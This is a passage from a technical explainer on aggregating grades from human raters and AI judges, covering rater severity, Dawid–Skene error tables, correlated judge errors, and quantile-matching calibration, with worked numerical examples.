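Raters can also be linked indirectly, for example if raters 1 and 2 grade some of the same responses, and raters 2 and 3 both grade some others. But each link adds error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.29, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.58. Having every rater grade the same small set of responses is safer.

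Giving each rater a single severity number also assumes that the rater is equally strict with all responses, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out may be unrealistic. For example, one number can't describe a rater who is strict only with long answers. In the summarisation data, the same rater's estimated severity varied between sources.

Severity also affects how a developer should interpret disagreement. Raters who differ greatly in severity can be expected to give the same comment different grades, according to *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). Each rater's consistency is therefore a better sign of quality than agreement between raters, which may come from a shared bias.

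AI judges can all grade the same responses, so overlap is easy to arrange. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 essays written for Brazil's national secondary school exam on the exam's 0 to 1,000 scale. The judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed in severity by up to 219 points. Switching to a newer model changed scores by up to 133 points, so a correction for one version may be wrong for the next.

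Sunkavalli then used human-scored essays to correct the judges. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark fell from 56 to 10 percent. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove, but each judge's disagreements about particular essays remained.

### A separate error table for each rater

A rater may be strict at the top of the scale and lenient at the bottom. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed describing each rater by a table of errors instead of one number. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls their model one of the most influential for crowdsourced labels.

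Let $h_m(k \mid c)$ be the probability that rater $m$ reports grade $k$ when the true grade is $c$, and let $\pi_c$ be the share of responses whose true grade is $c$. The probability of each true grade, given the reports of all M raters, is

$$P(c \mid g_1,\dots,g_M) \;\propto\; \pi_c\prod_{m=1}^{M}h_m(g_m \mid c)$$

Suppose true grades of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and a strict rater reports a 2 with probability 0.05 when the true grade is 1, 0.35 when it is 2, and 0.60 when it is 3. When this rater reports a 2, the true grade is a 3 with probability 0.60. If a second rater with the same probabilities independently reports a 2, that rises to 0.74. A majority vote would give the response a 2, even though its true grade is most likely a 3.

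At the start, the developer knows neither the true grades nor the tables. The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation, starts from a guess. It then alternates between estimating the probabilities of the true grades from the current tables and updating the tables from those probabilities.

With K grades, each rater's table has K(K−1) free numbers, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. That is 20 per rater for five grades and 90 for ten, compared with one for severity. A rater who has graded only a few items doesn't provide enough data to estimate the whole table, so *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler models to reduce overfitting.

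The Dawid–Skene model treats grades as unordered categories, so it has to learn from data that a rater is more likely to mistake a 5 for a 4 than for a 1. A developer could instead apply it separately to each threshold question, such as "Is the grade at least 3?" With five grades, this takes eight error rates per rater, two for each of the four questions. But the combined answers might then contradict one another. Suppose one rater gives a 2 and another gives a 4. If the model gives more weight to the first rater on "at least 3" and to the second on "at least 4", the combined grade is at least 4 but not at least 3. A weighted vote avoids such contradictions if each rater has the same non-negative weight at every threshold.

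The model also assumes that each response has one true grade. For response L, it has to treat either the 1s or the 5s as mistakes, even if the two groups of raters want different things from a response.

### Why nine judges can be worth only two

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make independent mistakes once the true grade is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. AI judges with similar training may break this assumption, in which case the model counts a mistake they share as several independent pieces of evidence.

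Correlation also limits what a developer gains from averaging. If $k$ judges' errors each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{v}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big] = \frac{v}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The number $n_{\text{eff}}$ says how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. As $k$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$.

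In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

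The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

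Better aggregation methods hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene model reached 70.7 percent, and weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers reached 72.2 percent. On pairwise preferences from RewardBench, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge. But a developer can't identify the best judge without correct answers, so a panel can still protect against choosing a poor one.

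Questions on which people disagree may cause some of the shared errors. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

The variance formula also applies to mean grades, though Kohli didn't test ordered grades. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 grade, averaging nine independent judges reduces the standard deviation to 0.33. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, it falls only to 0.68, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.63. The formula leaves out constant bias. If every judge grades half a grade too high, the average will also be half a grade too high.

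### Do people and judges find the same responses hard?

Disagreement between AI judges would be useful if it identified the responses that people also find hard to grade. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 open judge models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) graded each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

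The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people's grades and another to the judges' grades. For each grade, they calculated the difference between the actual grade and the one the model predicted from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. They call the average size of these differences for a given summary and criterion "residual hardness".

The rank correlation between people and judges was moderate for quality, at 0.371, but only 0.089 for residual hardness. With just the three human experts and the seven largest judges, it rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for residual hardness.

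AI judges and people had trouble with different criteria. Cong and colleagues called a grading task hard if its residual hardness was above the group's overall median. Grading consistency, or whether the article supports the summary's claims, was hard for AI judges in 74.7 percent of cases and for people in 50.8 percent. Grading coherence was hard for AI judges in 34.8 percent and for people in 57.3 percent. Sending human reviewers only the summaries that AI judges disagree about would therefore miss many that people find hard.

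Part of the weak correlation may be noise, because grades from eight people, and especially from three, give only a rough estimate of how hard a summary is. Low residual hardness also doesn't mean the grades are right. If all 17 judges overlook the same false claim, their grades may still match the model's predictions perfectly.

The Rasch models also use one ordered set of steps for all raters and criteria within each group. A judge that gives only 1s and 5s on the consistency criterion could therefore have large residuals even if it gives exactly the same grades every time.

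### Matching judges' grades to people's

Developers can also correct a judge's whole distribution of grades. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use a method called streaming quantile matching. It replaces a judge's grade with the human grade at the same position in the distribution:

$$\text{new grade} = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's grades that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human grade at that share. "Streaming" means the method updates both distributions after each new human-graded response.

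Suppose a judge gives 5 percent of responses a 2, 15 percent a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 40 percent a 5, while people give 10 percent a 1, 20 percent a 2, 30 percent a 3, 25 percent a 4 and 15 percent a 5. Sixty percent of the judge's grades are 4 or lower, and 60 percent of the human grades are 3 or lower, so matching the two distributions turns the judge's 4 into a 3. Its 3 becomes a 2 and its 2 becomes a 1, but its 5 stays a 5 because both distributions reach 100 percent there. The judge still gives 40 percent of responses the top grade, compared with 15 percent for people, because a map between whole grades can't separate responses the judge graded the same.

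Subasic and colleagues tested the method on 62,621 judgements from five datasets with five-point scales, including HelpSteer2 and SummEval. The four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The researchers set aside 30 percent of the data for testing and compared 17 methods. The table gives median results for some of these methods. The figures for the uncorrected judges were calculated from the reported improvements.

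| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with the judge's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

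The distance in the third column is the average number of grades by which one distribution has to move to match the other. The nearest-examples method averages the human grades of examples with similar judge grades. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map with the lowest squared error.

Quantile matching ranked first overall. Its clearest advantage is in matching the distribution, which it was designed to do. For individual grades, several simpler methods do about as well.

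A matching distribution is little evidence of accuracy, because quantile matching doesn't use the pairing of judge and human grades on each response. Shuffling the human grades among the responses would leave the map unchanged. Even a judge that graded at random could end up with a distribution similar to the human one.

The map also can't correct the order when a judge gives the worse of two responses a higher grade. Because the map never decreases, it can only keep that order or turn it into a tie. The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching can therefore help with an absolute cutoff, but it can't improve best-of-N sampling with a single judge. With several judges, correcting each one before averaging can change how the responses rank, because the maps change the spacing between each judge's grades.

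### Adding up several criteria

Suppose two medical answers get grades for correctness, clarity and tone. One gets 1, 5 and 5, and the other gets 4, 4 and 3. Both total 11, but the first is a well-written wrong answer.

The two answers tie because every step between grades counts equally. If the step from 1 to 2 on correctness counted double, the second answer would win by 12 to 11. An answer that is at least as good as the other on every criterion can never lose, as long as the weights are positive and higher grades get higher numbers. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the developer can make either one win by sufficiently enlarging a step between their grades on a criterion where that answer is better.

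Fixed weights, like those in the HelpSteer2 reward, don't remove this problem. Even equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because a criterion on which most responses get the same grade has little effect on their order. In the summarisation data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, for example, raters tended to give 7s for accuracy and coherence.

A rater's general impression of a response may also influence its grades on several criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. The sum of those grades then contains less information than the sum of the same number of independent grades would. Sunkavalli found that asking an AI judge about each criterion in a separate call halved this effect.

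With medians, the total can depend on whether the median is taken before or after adding up the criteria. Suppose three raters grade a response from 1 to 5 on two criteria. The first gives it 5 and 1, the second 1 and 5, and the third 5 and 5. The median on each criterion is 5, for a perfect total of 10. But the raters' totals are 6, 6 and 10, with a median of 6. Taking the median of each criterion first therefore gives the response a perfect total even though two of the three raters found a serious failure. Means don't have this problem, because the mean of the totals equals the total of the means.

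A developer can set a minimum grade for each important criterion before adding the grades up. For example, they can reject every answer with a correctness grade below 3, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a wrong diagnosis. This only requires checking whether each grade is below the threshold, without assuming anything about the spacing between grades. The developer can then rank the remaining answers by their totals.
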